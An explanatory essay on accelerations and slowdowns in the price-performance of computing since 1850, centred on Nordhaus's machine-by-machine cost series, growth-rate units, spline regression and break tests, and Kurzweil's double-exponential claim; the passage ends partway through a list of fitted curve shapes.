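# Accelerations and slowdowns in the price-performance of computing since 1850

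## Price-performance, growth rates and bends in a trend

The price-performance of computing is how much computing performance a dollar buys, and its inverse is the cost of computation. In 1850 people did nearly all arithmetic by hand. Mechanical calculators, vacuum-tube computers, transistors and microprocessors each made it cheaper. Much of the interest today is in graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel, and in the other processors that companies buy to train and run AI models. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimated that the cost of a standard computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006.

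The cost of computing fell slowly until the 1940s and then quickly, with a slower period in the 1970s and a faster one from the mid-1980s. After about 2005, the decline slowed for ordinary processors but was faster for GPUs and AI chips. Forecasts of AI hardware prices have to extend one of these trends, so they depend on how well the data establish that the rate changed, and when.

A typical modern series is Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025). It measures FLOP/s per dollar, the number of floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point) a GPU can do each second per inflation-adjusted dollar of its price. It excludes gains from better software. FLOP/s per dollar measures capacity, so to calculate the cost of one operation, an analyst must also assume how long and how hard the machine runs. Nordhaus assumed 2,000 hours of use a year,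 10 percent interest and 10 percent depreciation, and added running costs. While such assumptions stay fixed, capacity per dollar rises about as fast as cost per operation falls.

Analysts deflate prices by converting them all into the dollars of a single year. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023 in constant 2025 dollars, and by 45 percent in the dollars that buyers paid at the time. The difference hardly matters over three years. Over a century, however, inflation of 3 percent a year raises the price level about twentyfold, and a series in current dollars would understate the improvement by the same factor. The choice of deflator affects the annual rate less than the choice to deflate at all. When Nordhaus measured cost in hours of work instead of constant dollars,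 the total improvement was ten times larger, because wages had risen faster than prices, but over 156 years this added only 1.5 percentage points a year.

These series also need a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Steady percentage growth then appears as a straight line, and a lasting bend means the growth rate has changed. On an ordinary scale, steady growth looks like a sudden take-off. Something that doubles every two years for 40 years ends about a million times higher than it began, and its first 30 years fill the bottom 3 percent of the chart. With another decade of data, the apparent take-off moves a decade later, although the growth rate is the same.

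### Breaks and jumps

A break is a date at which the growth rate changes and stays changed. A jump is a one-time change in level, after which the old rate resumes. On a logarithmic chart, a break appears as a bend where two lines of different slope meet, and a jump appears as a vertical step between two parallel lines. Suppose a technology's price-performance grows at 3 percent a year (rates here are logarithmic, a unit explained below). If an invention makes it ten times better overnight and growth continues at 3 percent, it reaches about 18 times its starting level after 20 years. If the growth rate instead rises to 45 percent, with no jump, price-performance takes about five and a half years to catch up with the first case, but after 20 years it reaches about 8,100 times its starting level.

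*Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, from the AI forecasting research project AI Impacts, measures a jump in years of progress at the old rate. If a quantity stands at 600, has been gaining two units a year, and five years later reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. By this measure, a tenfold jump equals 77 years of progress in a trend of 3 percent a year but only five in a trend of 45 percent a year, which is below AI Impacts' ten-year minimum for counting a jump. So a large one-off improvement in computing would stand out before the 1940s and could easily pass unnoticed later.

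Some events bring both a jump and a change in the growth rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) finds that the number of books produced in western Europe jumped after the printing press arrived, and that the doubling time fell from 104 years to 43. While such a change is under way, nobody can tell whether it is a jump or a new growth rate, since one surprisingly high point fits either. AI Impacts' working rule was to wait for two surprises in a row and start a new trend at the third point. Recent AI chip data pose the same problem. Epoch AI found that price-performance grew only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as spending shifted to a new generation of Nvidia chips. The 49 percent annual growth rate is an average across both periods, and six quarters of fast growth are too few to show whether the rate has changed for good.

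### The units in which studies give growth rates

The logarithmic growth rate, r, is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of a quantity. Economists like it for fast-moving series because it adds up over time (20 years at 0.45 make 9, and the quantity grows by a factor of e⁹) and because it treats rises and falls alike. A doubling of price-performance is the same event as a halving of cost. In ordinary percentages one is a gain of 100 percent and the other a loss of 50, while in logarithmic terms they are +0.693 and −0.693. Converting takes four formulas:

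- ordinary yearly growth = e^r − 1
- doubling time in years = 0.693 / r
- years to a tenfold gain = 2.303 / r
- r = 2.303 × the base-10 logarithmic rate, which some authors call orders of magnitude (OOM) per year

A logarithmic rate of 45 percent (r = 0.45) means growth of about 57 percent a year, since e^0.45 is 1.57. At that rate, a quantity doubles in about 1.5 years (0.693 / 0.45) and grows tenfold in about five.

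| Logarithmic rate | Ordinary yearly growth | Yearly fall in cost | Doubling time | Tenfold gain | OOM per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 3% | 23 years | 77 years | 0.01 |
| 20% | 22% | 18% | 3.5 years | 11.5 years | 0.09 |
| 34.7% | 41% | 29% | 2 years | 6.6 years | 0.15 |
| 40% | 49% | 33% | 1.7 years | 5.8 years | 0.17 |
| 45% | 57% | 36% | 1.5 years | 5.1 years | 0.20 |
| 69.3% | 100% | 50% | 1 year | 3.3 years | 0.30 |

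Logarithmic and ordinary growth rates are nearly the same at 3 percent, which is why the distinction rarely comes up in economics. They differ widely at the rates found in computing, and published tables mix them, often labeling both "percent per year". Nordhaus works almost entirely in logarithmic rates, but one of his tables gives both, and the same 37 computers improve by 62 percent a year in logarithmic terms and 86 percent in ordinary terms. Epoch AI uses ordinary growth and also gives doubling times and orders of magnitude (OOM). AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) mostly gives the number of years to a tenfold gain.

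Nordhaus's and Epoch AI's rates of improvement are not directly comparable because they use different units. Nordhaus's average for computers over the six decades after 1945 is a logarithmic rate of 45 percent a year. Epoch AI's figure for AI chips since 2023 is 49 percent a year in ordinary growth, which is a logarithmic rate of 40 percent. AI chips have therefore improved more slowly than computers did over those six decades, leaving aside that the two series measure performance differently.

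### Spline regression and the Chow test

Real cost records scatter widely, because in any year some machines are bargains and others are not. Analysts therefore fit lines to the logarithms of the data. A spline regression fits several straight lines joined end to end, with the slope allowed to change only at chosen dates, called knots. With knots at k₁ and k₂ the equation is

ln(cost) = a + b·t + d₁·(t − k₁)₊ + d₂·(t − k₂)₊ + error

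where t is the year, and (t − k)₊ is zero before the knot and counts the years since the knot afterwards. Before k₁ cost changes at rate b, between the knots at b + d₁, and after k₂ at b + d₁ + d₂. The fitting procedure picks the values that make the squared errors as small as possible.

Nordhaus's table uses this additive layout, in which each d is a change of rate, so a reader has to add up the coefficients through a given period to get the rate for that period. Other authors set up the variables so that each coefficient is already a slope. Bacchetti's *Linear Splines* gives an example in which blood pressure rises by 0.10 units per year of age up to 40, by 0.45 from 40 to 60, and by 0.92 after that. The additive layout would show the same fit as 0.10, 0.35 and 0.47.

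His knots also stand ten years apart, from 1945 to 1995, so the fit can find changes only at those dates. If the true rate rose from 30 to 60 percent in 1980, halfway between the knots at 1975 and 1985, the fitted line would show roughly 30 percent before 1975, 45 percent for the next decade and 60 percent after 1985. A reader would see two mild accelerations at the wrong dates instead of one sharp one. Neighbouring estimates also depend on each other because the lines have to meet. A few unusually cheap machines near a knot therefore make cost seem to fall faster before it and more slowly after it.

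Some software chooses the knots from the data. *JOINPOINT*, by Chen, Feuer and colleagues, describes a US National Cancer Institute program that tries every permitted combination of dates. By default it accepts an extra bend only if randomly reshuffled data would seldom produce so large an improvement in fit. For liver cancer rates between 2000 and 2018, it placed bends in 2002, 2006 and 2015. Chen and colleagues consider the straight segments a useful simplification and do not really believe that rates of change stay constant for years and then shift suddenly. Likewise, a bend fitted at 1985 in a computing trend is weak evidence that anything in particular happened that year.

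Jumps are also hard to fit, because a joined line cannot step upwards. The tutorial *Splines vs Interactions* explains that an analyst can allow for a jump by adding a variable that switches on at a given date. Without it, the fit turns the jump into a steep stretch. A tenfold jump between two knots ten years apart would look like about 23 extra percentage points of growth a year for that decade. A single fast decade in a spline table may therefore be a jump.

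The Chow test checks whether a trend changed at a given date. *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions* (Chow, 1960) set out how to decide whether new observations belong to the same regression as earlier ones. In the common version, an analyst fits one line to the whole record, then separate lines before and after the date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test uses a statistic, F, that is large when the improvement is greater than chance alone would usually give.

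The main risk in testing for a break, described in Hansen (1992), is that an analyst who picks the date by looking for a bend in the chart may confirm a break where none occurred. The test is valid only if the date is chosen independently of the data. To avoid this problem, the economist Richard Quandt proposed in 1960 running the test at every plausible date and comparing the largest F-statistic with a higher threshold. The textbook chapter *Nonstationarity II* applies this method to a model of US economic growth. The largest F-statistic is 6.65, for a break at the end of 1980, which exceeds the 1 percent threshold of 6.02. For a single date fixed in advance, the threshold would have been about 3.8.

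The textbook search for a break date covers only the middle 70 percent of the record, because a handful of points on one side of a date is too few to estimate a trend line reliably. It therefore misses changes in the latest years. The test also rejects a constant trend when the change was slow, so a high F is good evidence that one rate does not fit the whole record but much weaker evidence of a sharp turn. The date of a change can also be uncertain. The best-fitting year for the acceleration of the 1940s was 1944, but Nordhaus could not statistically rule out the years around it.

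### Components, speed, throughput and cost

People often use "progress in computing" to mean any of four quantities. Components per chip, the subject of Moore's law, is the number of transistors and other parts on a chip. Single-thread performance is how fast a processor runs a single sequence of instructions. Throughput is how much work a processor completes per second when many tasks run at once. Cost per operation, unlike the other three, takes price into account.

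Suppose that a manufacturer doubles the components on a chip to fit two processors instead of one, and keeps the price the same. Throughput doubles if there is enough work to keep both processors busy, but a program that runs in a single sequence finishes no sooner. The cost per operation therefore halves for a buyer with many tasks but stays the same for a buyer with one. Ordinary processors changed in roughly this way after 2005.

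Price-performance can also change through price alone. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip, cost about $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Its specifications stayed the same, but in Epoch AI's data its performance per constant dollar rose by a quarter from early 2023 to late 2025, partly because the price fell and partly because of inflation. The specifications are peak speeds from the manufacturer's data sheet, and users can get considerably lower speeds.

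Growth in computing power can also slow sharply while its cost keeps falling at almost the same rate. Nordhaus compared the median machine of each decade and found that growth in computing power dropped from 25 percent a year between the machines of the 1960s and those of the 1970s to 8 percent between those of the 1970s and the 1980s. Cost per unit of computing power fell 31 percent a year over the first interval and 29 percent over the second. The median machine of the 1980s had less memory than its predecessor, so the likely explanation is that small, cheap computers had come to dominate the sample.

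The measured growth rate also depends on the kind of operation counted. AI Impacts cites 2008 estimates by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that apply the same set of processor prices to two measures of performance. Instructions per second per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years, and floating-point operations per second per dollar grew tenfold every 7.7 years, which are logarithmic rates of 41 and 30 percent a year.

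The main changes of rate that researchers have proposed since 1850, each with the quantity it concerns, are:

- **1940s:** acceleration in price-performance, as electronic machines replaced mechanical calculators
- **1970s:** slowdown in price-performance, with its exact timing and cause unsettled
- **About 1975:** slowdown in components per chip, from a forecast doubling every year to one every two years
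- **Mid-1980s:** acceleration in price-performance
- **About 2005:** slowdown in the single-thread performance of ordinary processors, while GPUs and later AI chips took a faster path in throughput per dollar
- **Mid-2024:** acceleration in the price-performance of AI chips, still too recent to tell from a jump

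## The cost of computing from 1850 to 2006, machine by machine

Nordhaus's series begins with clerks adding columns of figures in pencil and ends with the desktop PCs of 2006. It covers adding machines, punched-card tabulators, wartime computers, mainframes and minicomputers in between. He included the 253 devices for which he could find a price and some measure of speed.

He started from hand calculation because for most of the nineteenth century there was little else. By his estimate, manufacturers had built only about 690 calculating machines by 1880 and about 130,000 by 1910. The gain in speed was modest. In a comparison that the Burroughs Adding Machine Company published in 1909, a clerk took nine minutes to add a long list of figures by hand and a minute and a half with a Burroughs machine.

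### From addition times to test programs

The hard part of building such a series is measuring speed, because no single task suits both an adding machine and a PC. Nordhaus defines one unit of computer power as the speed of a person who, working by hand, can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds. On this scale, the VAX 11-780, a 1978 minicomputer that the industry long used as a benchmark, has about 150 million units. To connect manual calculation to the VAX, he chained together several measures, each suited to the machines of its time.

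For adding machines he used the time an addition takes. Many of them could not multiply, so he assumed that their operators multiplied by adding repeatedly. For computers, and for older devices where he had the figures, he used a formula by the roboticist Hans Moravec:

computer power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8]

Word length is the number of binary digits (bits) that a machine handles at once. Memory is also measured in bits, and times are in seconds. The numerator represents the information in each operation, and the denominator is the average time per operation for a machine that does seven additions for every multiplication. A clerk who works with five-digit numbers and holds one digit in the head has a word length of 16.6 bits and a memory of 3.3 bits. The numerator is then 16.0 and the denominator 16.1 seconds, which gives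 one unit.

For many computers built between 1944 and 1972 he also drew on a formula from 1966 by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation:

computer power = 10⁶ × (word length − 7) × memory / (calculation time + input-output time)

Knight based his formula on the instructions that real scientific and commercial programs used, and he counted the time a machine spent reading data and printing results. Doubling the memory of an early computer raises Moravec's index by about 3 percent but doubles Knight's. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002), an earlier draft of the same study, gives a version of Knight's formula that takes the square root of the memory term, so doubling the memory raises the index by 41 percent.

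Later machines have ratings in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), which is the clock rate in megahertz divided by the number of clock cycles per instruction. The series then uses scores on test programs, starting with Dhrystone, a short program from 1984, for the late 1980s. From 1993 it relies largely on tests by the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), whose tasks include compressing files, playing chess and simulating a crash.

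### What a second of computing cost

Nordhaus converted each machine's purchase price into a cost per computation by counting 20 percent of the price as yearly interest and depreciation, spreading that over 2,000 hours of use, and adding running costs such as the operators' wages. ENIAC, the US Army's electronic computer of 1946, cost about $3.3 million in 1996 dollars. Its interest and depreciation therefore came to $660,000 a year, or 9 cents for each of the 7.2 million seconds in 2,000 hours.

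The interest and depreciation rates hardly affect the trend, because a different rate would scale every machine's capital cost by the same factor. The assumption that each machine runs 2,000 hours a year is more doubtful. Army surveys of the 1950s listed the staff needed to run a computer around the clock (8,760 hours a year), while many home computers stand idle most of the day. If actual use fell as PCs replaced mainframes, the cost of computing fell more slowly in the 1980s than the series suggests.

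### Rates of decline by decade

The table below shows the results of Nordhaus's spline regression on inflation-adjusted cost, in logarithmic rates. The t-statistic is the change in the rate divided by its standard error, and chance alone rarely produces a value above 2.

| Period | Yearly fall in cost | Time for cost to halve | Change from previous period | t-statistic of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
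| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over 100 years | | |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 1.5 years | 44.5 points faster | 6.8 |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 1.6 years | 2.6 points slower | 0.2 |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 1.9 years | 6.2 points slower | 0.6 |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 3.2 years | 14.7 points slower | 1.9 |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 0.9 years | 52.7 points faster | 6.3 |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 1.1 years | 13.5 points slower | 1.2 |

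Only the accelerations of 1945 and 1985 are clearly significant. Each of the three slowdowns between them could be due to chance, although together they halve the annual rate of decline in cost, from 45 to 22 percent. The pre-war rate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, with a standard error of 1.0 percentage point. But cost was already falling by more than 40 percent a year in the two decades before Gordon Moore's first forecast about chips in 1965.

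A few unusually expensive machines in the mid-1980s could exaggerate the change at 1985, because neighbouring segments of a spline depend on each other. His coarser comparison is safer, with cost falling 37 percent a year from 1945 to 1980 and 64 percent a year after that.

### Relays, vacuum tubes and the break of the 1940s

Around the break that Nordhaus dated to about 1944, the power of machines rose much more than the cost per unit of computing fell. The median machine had about 18 units of computer power in 1900–1939 and about 1,670 in the 1940s, a 94-fold increase, while the cost of a million units fell only from about $92 to $26, in 2006 dollars. A second on the typical machine therefore cost roughly 26 times as much as before. The cost per unit began to fall fast only afterwards, by 39 percent a year between the median machines of the 1940s and the 1950s.

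The individual machines do not seem to follow the pattern in the medians, where a jump in speed comes before a break in cost. The table below compares seven entries from the list of machines in Nordhaus's 2002 draft, with a clerk set to 1.

| Device | Switching parts | Price (1996 dollars) | Speed | Computations per dollar | Capital as share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk with pencil, 1890 | none | $1 | 1 | 1 | almost none |
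| Burroughs Model 9, 1905 | mechanical | $5,600 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 18% |
| Harvard Mark I, 1944 | relays | $1.6 million | 89 | 1.1 | 87% |
| ENIAC, 1946 | vacuum tubes | $3.3 million | 40,000 | 250 | 96% |
| EDSAC, 1949 | vacuum tubes | $580,000 | 42,000 | 1,400 | 88% |
| IBM 704, 1956 | vacuum tubes | $9.8 million | 2.6 million | 5,300 | 93% |
| CDC 6600, 1964 | transistors | $32 million | 950 million | 630,000 | 97% |

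A relay is a switch that an electromagnet opens and closes, while a vacuum tube switches a current with no moving parts. The Harvard Mark I, built from relays, did about three additions a second, and a computation on it cost about as much as one by a clerk. ENIAC, which used vacuum tubes, did 5,000 additions a second for twice the price. In the 2002 list, every vacuum-tube machine of the 1940s was cheaper per computation than every relay machine. The relay machines ranged from slightly more expensive than a clerk to 12 times cheaper, and the tube machines were 22 to about 1,400 times cheaper. The median for the decade combines the two groups, so it isn't typical of either.

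The first electronic computers were very expensive to buy, but they were fast enough to make each computation cheaper than before. ENIAC did about 55 times as much computation per dollar as the Burroughs, and 14 times as much as the pre-war device in the list with the lowest cost per computation, a 1907 punched-card tabulator built to add. Price-performance also improved faster after ENIAC than it had before the war. The CDC 6600, 18 years later, did about 2,500 times as much per dollar as ENIAC, a rate of 43 percent a year.

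Both speed and cost in the 1940s are therefore best described by a jump together with a break in trend. A joined trend line cannot show a sudden jump, so the 45.1 percent rate for 1945–1955 probably includes some of it. The 42.5 percent rate for the following decade does not, because vacuum-tube machines were the norm by then.

The last column of the table helps to explain why progress before the war was so slow. Most of the cost of computing on the Burroughs came from running it, chiefly the operator's wages. The operator entered every calculation by hand, so a faster mechanism could save only part of the time. The Harvard Mark I and ENIAC carried out a sequence of commands on their own. EDSAC, at the University of Cambridge, also kept its program in memory, which let it repeat steps or choose between them. Hardware accounted for nearly the whole cost of computing on machines like these,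 so almost all of each gain in its speed went into making computation cheaper.

Nordhaus associates the break with the move from mechanical calculators to the ancestors of modern computers. He names stored programs, relays, vacuum tubes, better software and eventually the transistor, but does not try to separate their effects. Relays are an unlikely cause of the fall in cost, because the relay machines on the 2002 list offered so little improvement on clerks. The list is less useful for separating the effects of vacuum tubes and stored programs. EDSAC had both and did five times as much computing per dollar as ENIAC, but its price is a guess. The sources put it between £2,500 and $1 million, and Nordhaus used Moravec's figure of $100,000.

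Many early prices are uncertain because universities, armies and laboratories built single machines that they never sold. One historian puts the cost of the Harvard Mark I at $200,000 and another at $500,000. The price given for the Z1, a mechanical computer that Konrad Zuse built in Germany in 1938, is the cost of a reconstruction in 1989.

The pre-war calculators are no better documented. Nordhaus and his assistant Eric Weese found speeds for 32 technologies from before 1940, but Nordhaus considered the price and performance data reasonably reliable for only 12. Estimates of a single machine's speed differed by as much as a factor of three. Speed also depended on the user's skill. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best electric calculator operator in four events out of five, which implies that the champion was about four and a half times as fast as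 someone using pencil and paper. Japanese licensing examinations from the 1950s imply an advantage of only about 10 percent for an abacus user at the lowest grade.

Errors of this size are too small to explain the break. A threefold error at one end of a 90-year record changes its annual growth rate by about 1.2 percentage points, while the break is a change of 44 points. AI Impacts found a higher pre-war rate, a tenfold improvement every 20 years or about 12 percent a year, by reading a chart by Rieber and Muehlhauser that draws largely on Moravec's data. A rise from 12 to 45 percent would still be large, though it is easier to reconcile with a gradual acceleration.

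A more serious worry is that the measure of speed also changed in the mid-1940s, from addition times to formulas that give weight to memory. The memory of the median machine grew 26 percent a year between the 1940s and the 1950s. If Knight's index uses the square root of memory, this growth adds 13 points a year to the index, and half as much to the average of Knight's and Moravec's indexes that Nordhaus used for many machines of the period. Without the square root, both figures double. The new formulas may have made progress look somewhat faster, but they explain well under half of the acceleration.

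Nordhaus made a more direct check by comparing computer power in his series with the speed of addition. Addition is the same task on an adding machine and on a mainframe. From 1900 to 1978, the two measures grew at very nearly the same rate, so the break in the 1940s does not depend on the switch of formulas.

### The slow 1970s and the acceleration of the 1980s

The timing of the slowdown depends on the method. In the fitted lines, the slow decade is 1975–1985, at 21.6 percent a year. In the medians, the decline in cost had already slowed from 43 percent a year between the machines of the 1950s and those of the 1960s to about 30 percent a year over each of the next two intervals. Nordhaus wrote that he could not determine the timing or the cause.

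Part of the difficulty is that the measure of speed changed again around 1980, from formulas to benchmark scores. In the 2002 draft, Nordhaus defined his unit so that the VAX 11-780 would score exactly 1, but the average of the two formulas, which he used for that machine, gave it 6.38. A later model, the VAX 785, had a benchmark rating of 1.69, so the newer and faster computer appeared to have about a quarter of the power of the older one. An error of this size, spread over a decade, hides about 19 points of progress a year, which could create a false slowdown or make a real one look deeper.

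The published paper seems to have fixed the link. It rates a 1.7 GHz PC about five and a half times higher, relative to hand calculation, than the draft did. The slowdown still appears after the fix, which is some evidence that it was real.

The mix of machines changed at about the same time. The sample for the 1970s consists mostly of mainframes and minicomputers, and the sample for the 1990s almost entirely of PCs. The cost of a computation differed widely between these classes. In the 2002 list, a computation on the VAX 785 cost 33 times as much as one on IBM's PC/AT, also from 1985. Replacing mainframes and minicomputers with PCs in the sample would therefore look like rapid progress even if none of these machines had improved.

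One way around both problems is to compare machines of one kind, rated in one way. The 2002 list allows a few such comparisons:

| Machines compared | Rated by | Yearly fall in cost |
|---|---|---|
| IBM mainframes: 704 (1956) to 360/65 (1965) | formulas | 52% |
| IBM mainframes: 360/65 (1965) to 370/145 (1971) | formulas | 0% |
| IBM mainframes: 370/145 (1971) to 3031 (1978) | formulas | 21% |
| Digital minicomputers: PDP-11/20 (1970) to VAX 11-780 (1978) | formulas | 29% |
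| PCs: IBM PC (1981) to IBM PC/AT (1985) | benchmark index | 25% |
| PCs: IBM PC/AT (1985) to a 133 MHz PC (1995) | benchmark index | 58% |

Each row is based on only two machines, so the individual rates are rough. Still, they point to a real slowdown that began among IBM's mainframes in the mid-1960s, earlier than the fitted lines suggest, and to a real acceleration in the mid-1980s. Among PCs the acceleration was about 33 points, compared with 53 in the regression. There are too few machines to establish why the two figures differ, but the changing mix of machines is an obvious possible cause.

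Clock speeds follow a similar course, and measuring them requires no formula or benchmark. The median clock speed in Nordhaus's data rose 24 percent a year between the machines of the 1950s and the 1960s, 13 percent between the 1960s and the 1970s, 4 percent between the 1970s and the 1980s, and then 30 percent. The mix of machines distorts these medians too, because the small home computers of the 1980s had slow processors.

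AI Impacts reports that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom found the same pattern in instructions per second per dollar: slower growth in the 1970s and 1980s, then an acceleration to a tenfold gain every 3.5 years, or 66 percent a year. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because their data came from a price list by the computer scientist John McCallum that Nordhaus also used for many of his later machines.

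The acceleration of the 1980s, unlike that of the 1940s, came without a new basic technology. Nordhaus points out that the gains of the three decades before 2006 came from refining existing technology. Computers still ran stored programs, an idea from the 1940s, on descendants of the microprocessor that Intel introduced in 1971. He offers no specific cause for the change in 1985.

### Checks on the whole chain

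If each link in the chain of measures were slightly off, the errors could add up over 150 years. To test for this, Nordhaus had a colleague, Ray Fair, time simple arithmetic on a 1.7 GHz Dell PC. It did 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds and a trillion additions in 315 seconds. Nordhaus used these times and Moravec's formula to calculate that the PC was 4.7 × 10¹¹ times as powerful as a person working by hand, compared with 4.1 × 10¹¹ in the chained series.

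The match may be less exact than this, because the published times and formula, with 256 megabytes of memory, give a result nearer 1.5 × 10¹¹. But even a threefold error would change the average growth rate since 1945 by only about 2 percentage points a year. A larger limitation is that the test compares only the two ends of the chain. Errors in the middle, such as a bad link around 1980, could cancel out by the end, so the test is much stronger evidence for the total improvement than for the dates of the breaks.

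For recent machines, the choice of benchmark matters more. Between 1992 and 2002, performance per dollar grew 62 percent a year in the main series and 52 percent on WorldBench, a test of everyday PC programs. Reviewers also tested 30 PCs over 11 months with both WorldBench and a rival test, SYSmark98. WorldBench gave a growth rate of 24 percent and SYSmark98 gave 38 percent, and Nordhaus could not find out why they differed. The growth rates since 1985 are therefore uncertain by 10 percentage points or more. That is too little to remove the acceleration, but enough to make the difference between 74.3 and 60.8 percent hard to interpret.

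Two other biases probably make the series understate progress. Modern computers do many things that earlier machines couldn't do at any price, and a series based on those tasks would have fallen faster. The series also uses the price of the whole computer, although a growing share of that price pays for disks, ports and software. In late 2005, a Dell PC that cost $809 contained a processor worth $218. Nordhaus estimated that leaving out the other parts would raise the yearly fall in cost between 1965 and 2005 from 45 to 48 percent. His series also fell faster than official price indexes for computers, partly for this reason.

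### How the results changed between drafts

The study went through several versions, each with more machines, and comparing them is another way to test how firm the rates are. Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, used 107 devices and had checked the data for only 10 of the 18 earliest. The 2002 draft used 187, and the regression published in 2007 used 235 of the 253. Both drafts placed the knots at 1940, 1950 and so on, five years earlier than in the final paper.

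| Period in the drafts | 2001 draft | 2002 draft | Period in the 2007 paper | 2007 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1940 | rose 0.8% | rose 1.5% | Before 1945 | fell 0.6% |
| 1940–1950 | fell 56.3% | fell 51.2% | 1945–1955 | fell 45.1% |
| 1950–1960 | fell 42.4% | fell 46.2% | 1955–1965 | fell 42.5% |
| 1960–1970 | fell 19.1% | fell 26.5% | 1965–1975 | fell 36.3% |
| 1970–1980 | fell 31.2% | fell 25.3% | 1975–1985 | fell 21.6% |
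| 1980–1990 | fell 63.3% | fell 53.2% | 1985–1995 | fell 74.3% |
| 1990–2001 | fell 60.7% | fell 58.8% | 1995–2006 | fell 60.8% |

The acceleration of the 1940s is large and clearly significant in all three versions. The acceleration of the 1980s also appears in all three, but its t-statistic was only 1.7 in the 2001 draft, so it could have been due to chance. With more machines, the t-statistic rose to 3.2 in 2002 and 6.3 in 2007. The slowest period of the slowdown is the 1960s in the 2001 draft, the 1960s and 1970s about equally in the 2002 version, and 1975–1985 in the 2007 version. Although the 2001 and 2002 versions have knots in the same place, their rates differ by 10 points for the 1980s and 7 points for the 1960s, so differences of that size between neighbouring decades mean little.

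In 2001, Nordhaus saw no sign that the pace was slowing, and in 2007 he wrote much the same about innovation in computing. His estimate of the pace for 1995–2006 was lower than for the decade before, but not significantly. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, applied his regression method to newer processors and found that the decline in cost slowed only from the mid-2010s.

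## One break in the 1940s or a continuous acceleration

Nordhaus's fitted lines show almost no progress before the 1940s and rapid progress after. A rival reading of the same history is that the growth rate rose gradually throughout the twentieth century. The two readings differ most in their predictions, since the doubling time stays constant after a single break but keeps getting shorter under continuous acceleration.

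### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The best-known case for continuous acceleration is the inventor Ray Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), which plotted the speed per $1,000, in constant dollars, of 49 calculators and computers. On a logarithmic scale the points bent upwards. Kurzweil estimated that speed per $1,000 doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. In his account, each technology follows an S-curve of slow, then fast, then slow improvement, and a new one takes over when the old one nears its limits.

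He explains the acceleration by feedback. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, gives three equations, in which V is computing power per unit of cost, W is the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers, and N is the resources that people devote to computing:

V = c₁W  N = c₃e^(c₄t)  dW/dt = c₂NV

If N were constant, knowledge and computing power would grow exponentially at a fixed rate. Since N itself grows exponentially, their growth rate rises in proportion to it, which produces a double exponential. The looser derivation in the 2001 essay gives a curve whose growth rate rises by only a fixed amount each year, which Kurzweil also calls a double exponential.

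The formula he matched to the twentieth-century data is a true double exponential:

log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) / 100) − 11

The growth rate in the formula rises by 1.2 percent a year, so the doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 in 1950, 1.2 in 2000 and 0.9 in 2023. According to the feedback equations, resources for computing should also have grown by 1.2 percent a year. Kurzweil put them at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005, which would mean about $290 billion in 1905, when manufacturers had built fewer than 130,000 calculating machines in all. The feedback equations therefore don't explain the formula, though it may still describe the data.

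Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, also called the trend "faster than exponential", based on 150 computers from 1900 to 1997. He put the doubling time of computer power at two years from the 1950s through the 1970s, 18 months in the 1980s and one year by the late 1990s. These figures show no acceleration for three decades, so they fit a change of rate in the 1980s at least as well as a gradual acceleration.

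The table below compares Nordhaus's fitted rates with the rates that Kurzweil's formula gives for the middle of each period (1920 for the first). All rates are logarithmic.

| Period | Nordhaus's fitted lines | Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 1% | 22% |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 31% |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 35% |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 40% |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 45% |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 51% |
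| 1995–2006 | 61% | 58% |

Both columns total about 12 powers of ten from 1945 to 2006. But Nordhaus's rates fell over three decades while the formula's rates rose. If the slowdown of the 1970s was real, as comparisons between machines of the same kind suggest, the smooth curve is at best a long-run average.

### Statistical tests of the shape

Koh and Magee (2006), in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, assembled long records of progress in storing, transporting and transforming information. They used one measure of performance and one of performance per dollar for each task, giving six series, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. The storage series run from punch cards to optical disks, the transport series from single cables to optical ones, and the transformation series from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits. They fitted a straight line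 to the logarithm of each series, which assumes a constant growth rate.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested that assumption on the same data. Like Koh and Magee, they used only the record-setting points, those that beat everything before them. They also allowed for the fact that neighbouring points tend to lie on the same side of the trend, which makes a bend look more certain than it is if an analyst ignores it. They compared the plain exponential with three other curves, where y is performance, t is the year and the other letters are constants:

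- **Exponential with one break:** ln y = a + b·t + d·(t − k)₊. The doubling time is 0.693/b before the break at k and 0.693/(b + d) ever after.
- **Double exponential:** ln y = a + e^(m + n·t). The doubling time shrinks by the same percentage every year and never reaches zero.
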